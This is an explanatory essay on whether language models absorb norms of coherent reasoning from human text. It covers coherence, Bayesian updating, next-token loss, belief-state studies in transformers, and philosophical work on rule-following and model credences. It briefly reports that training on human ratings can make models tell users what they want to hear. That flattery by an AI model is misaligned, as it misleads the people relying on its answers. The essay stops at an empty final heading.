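# Whether language models trained on human text internalise the norms of coherent reasoning, and the limits of that claim

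## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and much of that writing argues for conclusions, works through calculations or weighs evidence. Besides vocabulary and facts, models may have learned the rules of coherent reasoning from this writing.

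According to one argument, language models trained on human text internalise the norms of coherent reasoning, so their own judgments tend to fit together and follow the evidence. On this view, predicting human writing well requires modelling the reasoning behind it, including what makes reasoning rigorous.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, gave an early, more cautious version called the Rationality Hypothesis: suitably designed and trained language models "may systematically display advanced rational skills". As they point out, this asserts only that such models can exist. One such model would verify it, and no single failing model could refute it. The two-sentence claim is bolder because it concerns what training on ordinary human text tends to produce, so the failures of ordinary models count against it. It also depends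 on the word "internalise", which can mean several things.

### The training stages

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. For example, if the text is "All whales are mammals and Moby is a whale, so Moby is a", a good model puts most of the probability on "mammal", a little on "fish" and almost none on "Tuesday".

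Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this exercise over the whole body of text. At each step the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have received a higher probability. The adjustment doesn't directly depend on whether the text is true, so if a joke in the training text calls Moby a fish, the adjustment for that joke raises the probability of "fish".

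A base model has had only pretraining. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, since written text does both. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to turn the predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, or on rewards for answers that prove correct. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used version, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, developers use the ratings to train a second model that predicts how much reward an output deserves, and those predictions guide further changes to the original model. This makes "mammal" more likely if the raters value truth, but if they value something else, it favours that instead.

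The claim is about pretraining. A finished assistant's consistency could come from pretraining or from later training, so base models, which have only been pretrained, are a better test of the claim.

### The norms

A coherence norm is a rule about how judgments must fit together, whether or not they are true. The simplest is logical consistency, which forbids accepting both that Paris is in France and that it is not. It also forbids accepting that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale while denying that Moby is a mammal. Someone who holds all three judgments must revise them but, as Hofweber and colleagues note, the norm may not specify how. Dropping a premise would restore consistency as well as accepting the conclusion would.

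Many judgments come in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A set of stated probabilities is probabilistically coherent if it agrees with at least one probability distribution. A forecaster who gives 90% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain violates this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the requirement for a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold. No credence may be negative, the credences in the listed possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in a broader proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

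The best-known argument for obeying this rule involves betting. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She will have spent $105 and will collect $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The argument has known weaknesses. A person may hate betting, and a sure loss seems to be a practical fault rather than the intellectual one the argument was meant to show.

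The philosopher James Joyce defends coherence by appealing to accuracy instead of money. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of a set of credences by adding up the squared distance of each from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The bettor's pair (0.75 and 0.30) scores 0.1525 if the statement is true and 1.0525 if it is false. The coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 scores 0.15125 and 1.05125, which is slightly better in both cases. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whichever propositions turn out to be true.

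Applying any of this to a language model takes one more step, because a model's probabilities attach to tokens and not to statements. Hofweber and colleagues propose a bridge. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model, add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, as(p), and of all that dissent, ds(p), and define the model's credence as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

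The definition does not require a model's credences in p and in its negation to sum to 1, so whether a given model is coherent has to be measured.

The norms so far concern judgments held at one time. Bayesian updating concerns change: on new evidence, credences should shift in the proportion that Bayes' theorem prescribes. Suppose you think your keys are in your coat (50%), your bag (30%) or the car (20%), and the coat turns out to be empty. The coat drops to zero and the other two scale up by the same factor, to 60% and 40%, keeping their ratio of three to two. Evidence often favours a hypothesis without ruling anything out, and then the rule is easiest to state in odds:

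$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The last factor measures how much more probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false.

Weighting sources by their reliability follows from the same formula. Suppose you have no idea whether a shop is open, and you ask two neighbours. One is right nine times in ten, whether the shop is open or shut, and the other guesses. Your odds that the shop is open should go from even to nine to one if the reliable neighbour says it is, but shouldn't change if the guesser does. The formula takes reliability as an input, though, so someone who mistook the guesser for the reliable neighbour could apply it correctly and still end up far too confident.

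People are calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence should be correct. Unlike the coherence norms, calibration requires a comparison with the world. It is also less demanding than it sounds. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

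### Coherence and accuracy

A forecaster can be coherent and still be wrong. One who is certain that Ada will beat Ben and Carol in an election has credences of 1, 0 and 0. These are coherent because none is negative, they sum to 1, and his credence that Ada or Ben will win equals the sum of his credences in each. No one can sell him a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens, because his bets lose only if Ada does. If Ben wins, his Brier score is 2, the worst a coherent forecaster can get. A rival who gave Ada 0.1, Ben 0.9 and Carol 0.1 would be incoherent, because her credences sum to 1.1, but she would score 0.03, which is much better.

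Some Bayesians would object that coherence also forbids certainty about matters of fact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as an open dispute. But credences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 satisfy that stricter rule and are nearly as wrong.

Updating on evidence does not guarantee that bad starting credences will be corrected. It multiplies each credence by some factor, so a credence of zero stays at zero. Even without zeros, the result depends heavily on the starting credences. Two reasoners who both follow Bayes' theorem exactly can see a hundred black ravens and no exceptions, and one can become more confident that the next raven is black while the other becomes less confident, because they started with different coherent credences.

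A language model's accuracy on tests is different from its consistency. A model can answer most factual questions correctly while contradicting itself on the rest, and it could in principle hold a set of falsehoods that support one another. The claim that models internalise norms of coherent reasoning is primarily about how their judgments fit together and respond to evidence.

### Three readings of "internalise"

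On the weakest reading, a model *represents* a norm if it can tell, or predict, what follows the norm and what breaks it. It would support this reading if the model could pick out the valid argument from pairs on unfamiliar subjects, or continue a careful author's proof as that author would. A model can represent a norm whether or not it follows it, just as a novelist needs to understand clear thinking well to write a convincing muddle-headed character.

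A stronger reading is that the model *conforms* to the norm, meaning that it usually acts as the norm requires. Evidence for this has to come from checking the model's own answers against one another across many questions and wordings.

A still stronger claim is that the norm *governs* the model, meaning that the model corrects itself because of the norm, even under contrary pressure. Either of two behaviours would support this claim: the model repairs its own contradictions unprompted, or it stays consistent when something else, such as an insistent user, pushes it the other way. It would be stronger evidence if researchers found the internal state that registers a contradiction and the repairs stopped when they disabled it.

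Philosophers have long distinguished conforming to a rule from being governed by it. In *Epistemic Rules*, Boghossian (2008) argues that conforming to a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it. It isn't necessary because someone who is following a rule can misread the situation or make a mistake in carrying it out. It isn't sufficient because any stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many rules, and nobody would say the person was following them all. His example is a man who answers an email the moment it arrives. He may have a policy of doing so, or he may just have happened to answer this one. His reply counts as rule-following if his acceptance, or "internalization", of the rule explains it.

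For people, Boghossian also requires that the rule serve as the person's reason. He does not require this of a calculator, which has no reasons, though its internalised rule for addition explains its answers. Here, being governed by a norm requires only that the internalised norm explain what the system does, as the calculator's rule explains its answers. This leaves open the philosophical dispute over whether norms of rationality apply to models.

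Infinitely many rules fit any finite record of behaviour, which matters when testing models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise yields 5. The record of someone who has only ever added small numbers fits both operations equally well. Similarly, the record of a model that never contradicts itself in calm conversation fits both "avoid contradictions" and "avoid contradictions unless the user wants one". More calm conversation will not distinguish these two rules, but putting the model under pressure will, although there will always be further rules that the next test might have to exclude.

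A model can also represent a norm without being governed by it, and the reverse is possible too. A model may explain the law of non-contradiction well and break it in the next paragraph. Broome (2012), commenting on Boghossian's work, agrees with him that the most basic rule-following cannot depend on a belief that one should act as the rule requires. If that is right, a norm could govern a model that cannot state it.

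An example shows how the readings differ. A user asks a model to review an essay about a local museum. According to the second paragraph, the museum has never charged for entry, but according to the sixth, entry fees paid for a new roof in 1998. The model flags the conflict, which is evidence that it represents the norm, at least for contradictions of this sort. Later, in separate conversations, users ask the model whether the museum has ever charged for entry and how it paid for the roof, and the answers are consistent. This is evidence that the model conforms to the norm, though weak evidence if it could have taken both answers from a single well-edited guidebook.

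Now suppose the author likes both paragraphs and, with some irritation, presses the model several times to confirm that both are true. If the model agrees, it still represents the norm, since it found the conflict itself, but the norm did not govern it here. If it refuses, that is some evidence that the norm governs it, but post-training might have made it resist users' objections in general. So the test needs a second version in which the author brings the museum's 1998 accounts, which list entry fees. A model that resists objections in general would keep repeating that entry was always free, while one governed by the norms of evidence would give up that belief and still decline to confirm both paragraphs.

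People often treat evidence for one of these readings as evidence for another. When a model scores well on a logic exam, which shows that it can identify valid arguments, they conclude that it argues validly. When its answers agree under friendly questioning, they conclude that it cares about consistency. They also make the opposite mistake of treating a single contradiction in a model's output as proof that it has no grasp of logic, even though people who understand logic contradict themselves too.

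The same confusion can arise with the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many current models write before an answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) observes that users increasingly interpret this text as a readable account of the computation behind the answer. A trace that carefully weighs two sources shows that the model can write such text, but not that the weighing determined the answer. Testing that would require changing the evidence or the trace and checking whether the answer also changed.

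## Why predicting human text would require modelling how people reason

Nothing in the pretraining procedure mentions logic or evidence. The argument that it should teach models about reasoning anyway goes like this:

1. People wrote most of the training text, and they were thinking while they wrote it.
2. Pretraining lowers the model's average penalty on that text. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.
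3. In some places the next token depends on a valid inference from what came before. Only a predictor that tracks the inference can reliably give that token a high probability.
4. So pretraining favours models that track people's inferences, and doing this across many subjects requires some model of what makes an inference valid.

Researchers call the average penalty the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

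$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the logarithm is base 2, the penalty is measured in bits. The penalty is zero for a token to which the model assigned probability 1, one bit for probability 1/2, and two bits for probability 1/4.

Few people would deny that thinking people wrote the text, and the claim about the loss is true by definition. It is doubtful whether modelling the writer's inferences is the only way to predict some passages, and unclear how much of the loss depends on those passages.

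### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known illustration in a 2022 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* He imagined a neural network that has read a mystery novel up to the sentence where the detective names the culprit. He argued that the network must have understood something significant about the book to predict that name well. He added that "understanding" is a vague concept, but that anyone can measure how well a network predicts the next word.

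Suppose a novel has five suspects and is 100,000 tokens long, and the culprit's name is a single token near the end. A reader with no idea who did it gives each suspect a probability of 1/5, so their loss on that token is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. A reader who has worked through the clues and gives the true culprit a probability of 90% has a loss of −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. Following the clues therefore reduces the loss by 2.17 bits.

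Giving one suspect 90% is also a risk. If the reader splits the other 10% evenly among the remaining four suspects and one of those four did it, the penalty is −log₂ 0.025 = 5.32 bits. Readers this confident will average 0.67 bits a novel if they are right nine times in ten, which is far better than guessing. If they are right only half the time, they will average 2.74 bits, which is worse than guessing. So the loss favours calibration as well as cleverness, at least on questions whose answers appear in the text.

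The incentive is real but tiny. Spread over 100,000 tokens, 2.17 bits is about 0.00002 bits a token. If a model's loss on the novel averages three bits a token, it could get the same reduction by predicting commas very slightly better.

The argument also applies to text other than the last pages of novels. Suppose that following an inference saves half a bit on one token in every thousand, across court judgments, bug reports, proofs and arguments about football. That averages 0.0005 bits per token, more than twenty times the saving in the novel example, and the same skill helps with all of these texts. The half-bit figure is hypothetical, like the novel, and how strongly training favours modelling people's reasoning depends on the true figure.

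Sutskever used the example again in a talk with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after GPT-4's launch. According to Thompson's edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that the better a network predicts the next word, the better it understands the text. This seems to hold at best as a tendency, because plots account for so little of the average loss that two models could have almost the same loss even if only one of them follows plots. Sutskever also said in the talk that the networks' reasoning was not yet at the level of their other abilities.

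There was some early evidence that prediction can teach a network something nobody labelled. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit inside it that tracked whether the review was favourable. This makes sense because a reviewer's mood affects many of the words that follow, though whether an argument is valid affects fewer.

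### Prediction can be harder than writing

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so a model trained to predict human writing need not be limited to reasoning as well as the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each the product of two primes, with the two primes printed after it. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, which is easy. A predictor reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for large enough primes.

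Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing a paper copies down the results of an experiment, but a predictor would have to work them out before seeing them. People make slips in conversation without trying, but predicting which slip someone will make requires an accurate model of the speaker. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character well without being error-prone herself.

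If Yudkowsky is right, the training loss can favour abilities beyond those of humans. But this doesn't support the claim that models reason as people do. He concluded that it would be surprising if they did, since predicting text is a different task from being a human.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that such models are predictors and could in the limit become much smarter than people. But he replied that the loss alone does not settle whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting what a person would say. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of a person thinking through the same question step by step. If the step-by-step version gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, which lead to correct conclusions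 for the same reasons they do when people take them. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. Direct prediction can use everything the model has absorbed about news stories, which is more than any person has, but copying human steps seemed to him more useful for most practical work.

He also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction is evidence of much in models that are nowhere near perfect. An example from the same discussion is a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play is extremely hard because it requires breaking the encryption. But a program can win a third of its games by guessing, so the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence of what such a program has learned.

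The disagreement matters for coherence norms. Two models could have the same loss even if one copies human reasoning steps and the other finds answers some other way. The first also picks up whatever makes those steps valid, and any mistakes people tend to make in them. The second may need the steps only to predict text in which someone writes them out.

### Many authors and one predictor

So far the writer has been one person. The training text has millions of authors of very different abilities, and often nothing says who is writing. A predictor that doesn't know the author has to average over the possibilities. If c is the text so far, x is what comes next and a ranges over possible authors, then

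$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid c)\; p(x \mid a, c)$$

This is the law of total probability. We multiply the probability that each author is writing by the probability that this author would write x, then add the results across authors. The context affects both probabilities, because it is evidence about who the author is and it influences what each author would write next.

Suppose that experts are 20% of the people who answer a certain kind of question online, and that they get it right 95% of the time while everyone else gets it right 30% of the time. Without any clue about who is answering, the probability that the next answer is correct is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.43. Now suppose the question uses a notation that is ten times more likely to appear when an expert is answering. The odds that an expert is answering rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 0.71, and the probability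 of a correct answer rises to about 0.76.

A perfect predictor of this text would therefore reproduce errors wherever they are likely. In the plain case, it would assign the correct answer a probability of only 43%, even if it could easily work out the answer. Assigning a higher probability would increase its loss, because the people it is predicting are wrong 57% of the time.

The effect of this on a model's output depends on whether people make the same mistake. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, each gets about 6%, and the correct answer is still the most likely. A program that always gave the most likely answer would then be right every time on questions like these, which is better than even the experts do. If everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, that answer gets 57%, and the same program would be wrong every time. Researchers have to measure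 how often real models repeat shared human errors.

The mixture also affects how a model continues its own text. Only about 2% of wrong answers come from experts, so after the model produces a wrong answer, the text looks very much like a non-expert's, and the probability that the next answer is correct falls from 0.43 to 0.31. After a correct answer, that probability rises to 0.59. These figures assume that an author's answers are independent of one another once we know whether the author is an expert. One mistake therefore makes another more likely, and an ideal predictor would go back and correct the first only if authors of that kind usually would.

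In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever disputed the claim that next-token prediction can't surpass human performance. He suggested that you could ask a smart enough network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. In the formula, such a request shifts weight towards the best authors, but with the invented numbers, that reaches at most the experts' 95%. To do better, the model would have to extrapolate to an author better than any in its training text, and the formula doesn't determine whether it would do so correctly.

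### Small networks that track hidden states

The mixture formula describes what an ideal predictor would compute, but a trained network might do something quite different. Researchers have tested this on artificial processes simple enough that they can calculate the ideal answer exactly.

The usual choice is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state. Take a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If a 0 appears, it was the fixed 0 with probability 2/3 and the random bit with probability 1/3. If a 1 comes next, the 0 must have been the fixed one, because the random bit is always followed by a 0. The observer now knows that the next bit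 is random and that a 0 and a 1 will follow it.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write the observer's credences in the hidden states as a row of numbers η. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table giving, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting token x and moving from one to the other. After seeing x, the new credences are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator is the total probability of seeing x and makes the credences sum to 1. The resulting set of credences is called a belief state.

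Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They trained the networks only to predict the next token. They recorded each network's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token, and fitted a linear formula to predict the ideal belief states from them. For a process with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and the formula recovered the same fractal from the activations. When the researchers shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the inputs, the fractal no longer appeared.

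Their other main experiment used a process that emits two random bits and then a bit that depends on whether they match. Many different belief states in this process imply the same prediction for the next token, as in the simpler example above, where the next bit is a coin toss both before the observer has seen anything and after "0, 1". The networks kept these states distinct, even though predicting the next token alone doesn't require it. The distances between their internal representations closely matched the distances between ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Keeping the states distinct is useful because two states that imply the same next token may lead to different predictions later, when a network that had discarded the difference could no longer recover it.

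This work also gives Yudkowsky's point a formal counterpart. The process with the matching bits has five hidden states, but an ideal predictor of it has to distinguish 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues explain that a predictor that knows exactly how a process works must still infer what state it is in. They extend this to people, saying that a model has to work out from the context both which user it is dealing with and what state that user is in. This is the mixture of authors, except that each author's state also changes as the text goes on.

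Finding belief states in a network doesn't show how it computes them, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks carried out Bayesian updates. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, took up that question. Bayesian updating goes one token at a time, each new belief building on the last, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all the earlier tokens at once. They found that attention gets by with an approximation:

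$$P(S) + \sum_{s}\big[P(S \mid z_s) - P(S)\big]$$

An early part of the network starts with the credence in state S before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier token z_s, as if that token were the only evidence. This is like assessing each witness's testimony by itself and adding up the results, without considering how the testimonies fit together. A later part of the network then adjusts the result so that it is close to the full Bayesian belief. The networks' architecture therefore determined how they approximated the norm. In some versions of the process, the corrections have to alternate in sign, which a single attention unit can't produce, and networks with only one such unit predicted worse until the researchers added another.

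### From toy processes to prose

These networks learned from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and nobody can write down the hidden states of English. Shai and colleagues point out that the full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the network has room for. A model would therefore have to compress it, and what it would discard is unknown.

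Three studies from 2026 come closer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models on sequences of 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, from 40 hidden processes the models had never trained on. Late in the sequence, the researchers could read the ideal belief states from the activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When they overwrote the belief inside the models with a different one, the predictions shifted to match it, but this didn't happen when they inserted a belief chosen at random. This is evidence that the models use the representation. However, Qwen3.5-9B, the model the paper features, typically predicted about as well as a rule that looks only at the last three to five letters. The researchers also chose processes whose sequences were fairly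 predictable, and they tested letter strings rather than prose.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions, moving through the eight in a fixed ring. He then trained a small model from scratch on that text. From the small model's activations, he could identify the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing model and 12.5% for random guessing. Most of this accuracy came from recognising each direction by its effect on the words. Another small model, trained on text where the direction jumped at random, did nearly as well on the same documents (R² of 0.41 against 0.49), so knowledge of the ring added only a little.

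Only Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a large model, Gemma-2-9B, for such structures on ordinary web text with nothing planted in it. He found 13 groups of internal features that might encode credences over three or more alternatives. In five of them, the combined position predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did in at least some cases, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. One of the five, which seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person, also responded well when he intervened on it. Levinson calls these results preliminary, and they are far from showing that the model tracks whether a conclusion follows.

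There is also a gap that better experiments of this kind won't close, because the beliefs in all of them are about the process that produces the text. Suppose a believer in a flat earth writes an essay and contradicts himself about the horizon. An ideal predictor would apply Bayes' rule perfectly, become more confident that the essay has this sort of author, and predict the next contradiction. It would produce incoherent text even though its credences about the author were coherent.

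### Whether cheaper regularities would do

A predictor may get most of the benefit of tracking an inference by simpler methods, which is an objection to the claim that it must track the inference to achieve a low loss. In the earlier example of the novel with five suspects, a reader who ignores the clues but knows the genre can rule out the first person the police arrest, the obvious heir and the detective's old friend. That leaves two suspects and a loss of one bit. Knowing the genre reduces the loss by 1.32 bits, about 60% of the careful reader's reduction, without any reasoning about the crime. If the training text also includes reviews that give away the ending, memorising them will reduce the loss even further.

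McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested for dependence of this kind in five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. They used tasks with a fixed procedure and a single right answer, where it shouldn't matter how common the answer is as a piece of text. It mattered a lot. These are some of the figures for GPT-4:

| Task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
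| Decoding a simple cipher (probable or improbable answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words (probable or improbable answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher (probable or improbable input) | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |

It also did well on a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, a standard puzzle on the internet. But it did badly with a shift of 12, which is more than a hundred times rarer. Anyone who understands how to shift letters by 13 can also shift them by 12.

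These models are all more than two years old, and the percentages don't describe current ones. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an answer directly, though having the model work through the problem first can raise accuracy substantially. They argued only that improbable cases are harder for such models, not impossible. They attributed the pattern to next-word prediction because it makes up most of the training, but they treated this as a conjecture and left the effects of later training for future work.

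GPT-4 decoded 13% of the improbable sentences. A program that knew which sentences were common but nothing about ciphers would almost never decode one, so the results don't show that the models used only simple regularities. GPT-4 seems to have applied the decoding procedure unreliably and fallen back on what people usually write. That fallback makes sense when a letter is smudged, because the reader has to combine unclear marks with a sense of what the writer probably meant. Here the letters were clear, so any uncertainty came from the model's own decoding.

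How far a model goes beyond such shortcuts should depend on how much of its limited capacity they take up and how often they lead to wrong predictions. A rule of inference applies equally to whales, tax codes and train timetables, whereas the trick about the obvious heir works only in detective novels, so the rule becomes more useful as the text becomes more varied. But training favours the rule only weakly where a shortcut nearly always agrees with it. A model that predicts that a conclusion will reuse the words of its premises will do well on "all whales are mammals, Moby is a whale, so Moby is a mammal". It will do just as well on the invalid "all whales are mammals, Moby is a mammal, so Moby is a whale" whenever a careless author has written that instead.

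## Whether a model that predicts reasoning is bound by its norms

A base model that completes a careless author's argument with the wrong conclusion may have predicted the text perfectly. But it has reasoned badly only if norms of reasoning apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether coherence norms apply to language models, and they distinguish three cases. A toaster is *arational* because the norms don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because the norms apply to her and she breaks them. Someone who follows the norms that apply to her is *rational*.

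Contradictions in a model's answers are not enough to show that it is irrational, because the norms of coherent reasoning may not apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models are generally arational, while models trained to be truthful are subject to these norms and can follow or violate them.

### Truth as the standard of belief

The argument starts from what distinguishes beliefs from other mental states that represent the world. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that she is. But if she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it gives her useful confidence in the kitchen. Philosophers often express this by saying that belief aims at truth.

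Hofweber and colleagues grant that a language model's internal states may represent the world, but they argue that a base model has no beliefs for coherence norms to apply to. Pretraining adjusts the model's states only to give the right probabilities to the next token, so a state that helps with this does its job whether or not it is true. If a simpler but inaccurate picture of the world predicted the text better, it would be the right one for the model to have. Truth is therefore not the standard of correctness for any of the model's states, as it would be for a belief.

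Post-training can make truth a standard for a model's internal states. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects those states partly because they contribute to truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a camera feed, or training text chosen for being true, might do the same. Once a model has beliefs, the coherence norms follow. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so at least one is defective. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences is less accurate than some coherent set, which supports the norm of probabilistic coherence.

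This conflicts with the claim that models get the norms of reasoning from human text. Pretraining might still teach a model what coherent reasoning looks like, but a contradiction would count as a fault in the model only after later training had rewarded it for truth.

The verdict doesn't settle how base models behave. A norm can apply to irrational people without governing their behaviour, and a rule can govern an arational system, as the addition rule governs a calculator. If a base model reliably repaired its own contradictions because of something it learned in pretraining, that would be notable, but Hofweber and colleagues could still call the model arational.

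It is also unclear how much post-training selects for truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they *believe* to be true. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), training on ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. But the AI researcher Owain Evans, in the dialogue *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, says that GPT-4 and Claude 3 were more truthful than their base models after such training. Both descriptions could be right. If raters reward true answers about geography and flattering answers about the user's poems, the model's states would aim at truth on one subject and at approval on the other. Hofweber and colleagues therefore seem too quick to treat training on human ratings in general as meeting their condition.

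Their view also has an odd consequence. They say it matters whether developers chose the training text because it was true or whether it just happened to be true. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same text with the same program, but one chose the text for its truth and the other because it was cheap. Only the first developer's model would have beliefs, though no test of the models could detect the difference. Some philosophers accept results like this because they think what a thing is for depends on its history.

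### Credence from token probabilities

Coherence of credences makes sense only for a model that has credences. The last of three attempts to define them is Hofweber and colleagues' formula, which divides the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent.

The simplest way to measure a model's credence in p is to ask "Is it the case that p?" and take the probability of "yes". This is too low because some of the probability goes to other forms of assent, such as "yeah" or "indeed". Adding those helps, but the total is still too low if evasive replies are likely. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.48, other forms of assent 0.06, dissent 0.06 and evasive replies 0.40. The first method gives a credence of 0.48 and the second 0.54. Leaving out the evasive replies gives 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9, which seems right because assent is nine times as likely as dissent.

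Now suppose the same model, given the negation of p, assigns probability 0.12 to assent and 0.28 to dissent. Its credence in the negation is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. The two credences add up to 1.2, so the model is incoherent and vulnerable to a Dutch book.

Replies such as "I am quite sure that p" don't count as assent under this definition. A speaker should sound as sure as she is, and Hofweber and colleagues want to be able to check whether a model meets this norm. If the model's confident wording helped to determine its credence, the check would be partly circular. They also restrict the account to beliefs that show in a model's answers, so the account would fail for a model that can lie.

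For a base model, the formula's result may have little to do with belief. A perfect predictor matches the split in people's answers, so if 43% of them said "yes" and the rest "no", the formula would give it a credence of 0.43. This fits Hofweber and colleagues' view that base models have no beliefs, but it means anyone applying the formula has to know what the training rewarded.

### Learning from incoherent text

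Models learn from text, which contains many contradictions, whereas the world that people learn from contains none. Hofweber and colleagues argue that requiring a base model to be coherent would conflict with its task of learning that text.

A model can contradict itself even if everyone who wrote its training text is consistent, because it may combine their judgments. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson trained models on text from simulated authors whose beliefs they had specified, and found that pretraining combined the authors' judgments. Suppose one guidebook author thinks a museum is free and open on Sundays, a second thinks it is free but shut on Sundays, and a third thinks it charges but opens on Sundays. Two of the three say it is free, and two say it opens on Sundays, but two deny that it is both. A model that always gave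 the majority's answer would contradict itself.

The probabilities behind those answers, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, are coherent because they match a distribution that gives each author's view a probability of 1/3. An average of coherent credences is coherent as long as each author keeps the same weight from question to question. Hofweber and colleagues say that a base model's credence in a statement and in its negation could both exceed 50%. Disagreement between authors could produce that only if some authors contradicted themselves, or if the wording of the questions changed which authors were likely to be answering.

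The conflict persists after post-training. If a model trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may have broken a norm of rationality, or it may have faithfully learned inconsistent text. To tell which, researchers would need to control how consistent the training text is, and checking a large body of ordinary text for consistency is computationally infeasible. Hofweber and colleagues describe related work that trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which they take as evidence that rational norms affect models. But a model that only copied the statistics of its text would do the same, so the result seems to fit faithful learning at least as well.

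They do not extend their conclusion to Bayesian updating, because they see no clear sense in which a language model receives evidence. Developers can edit its beliefs or retrain it, but those changes are not the model's responses to reasons. This is the weakest part of their case, because they accept that people get evidence by being told things, and a user who pastes the museum's accounts into a conversation seems to be telling the model something.

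### Whether predicting text selects for truth

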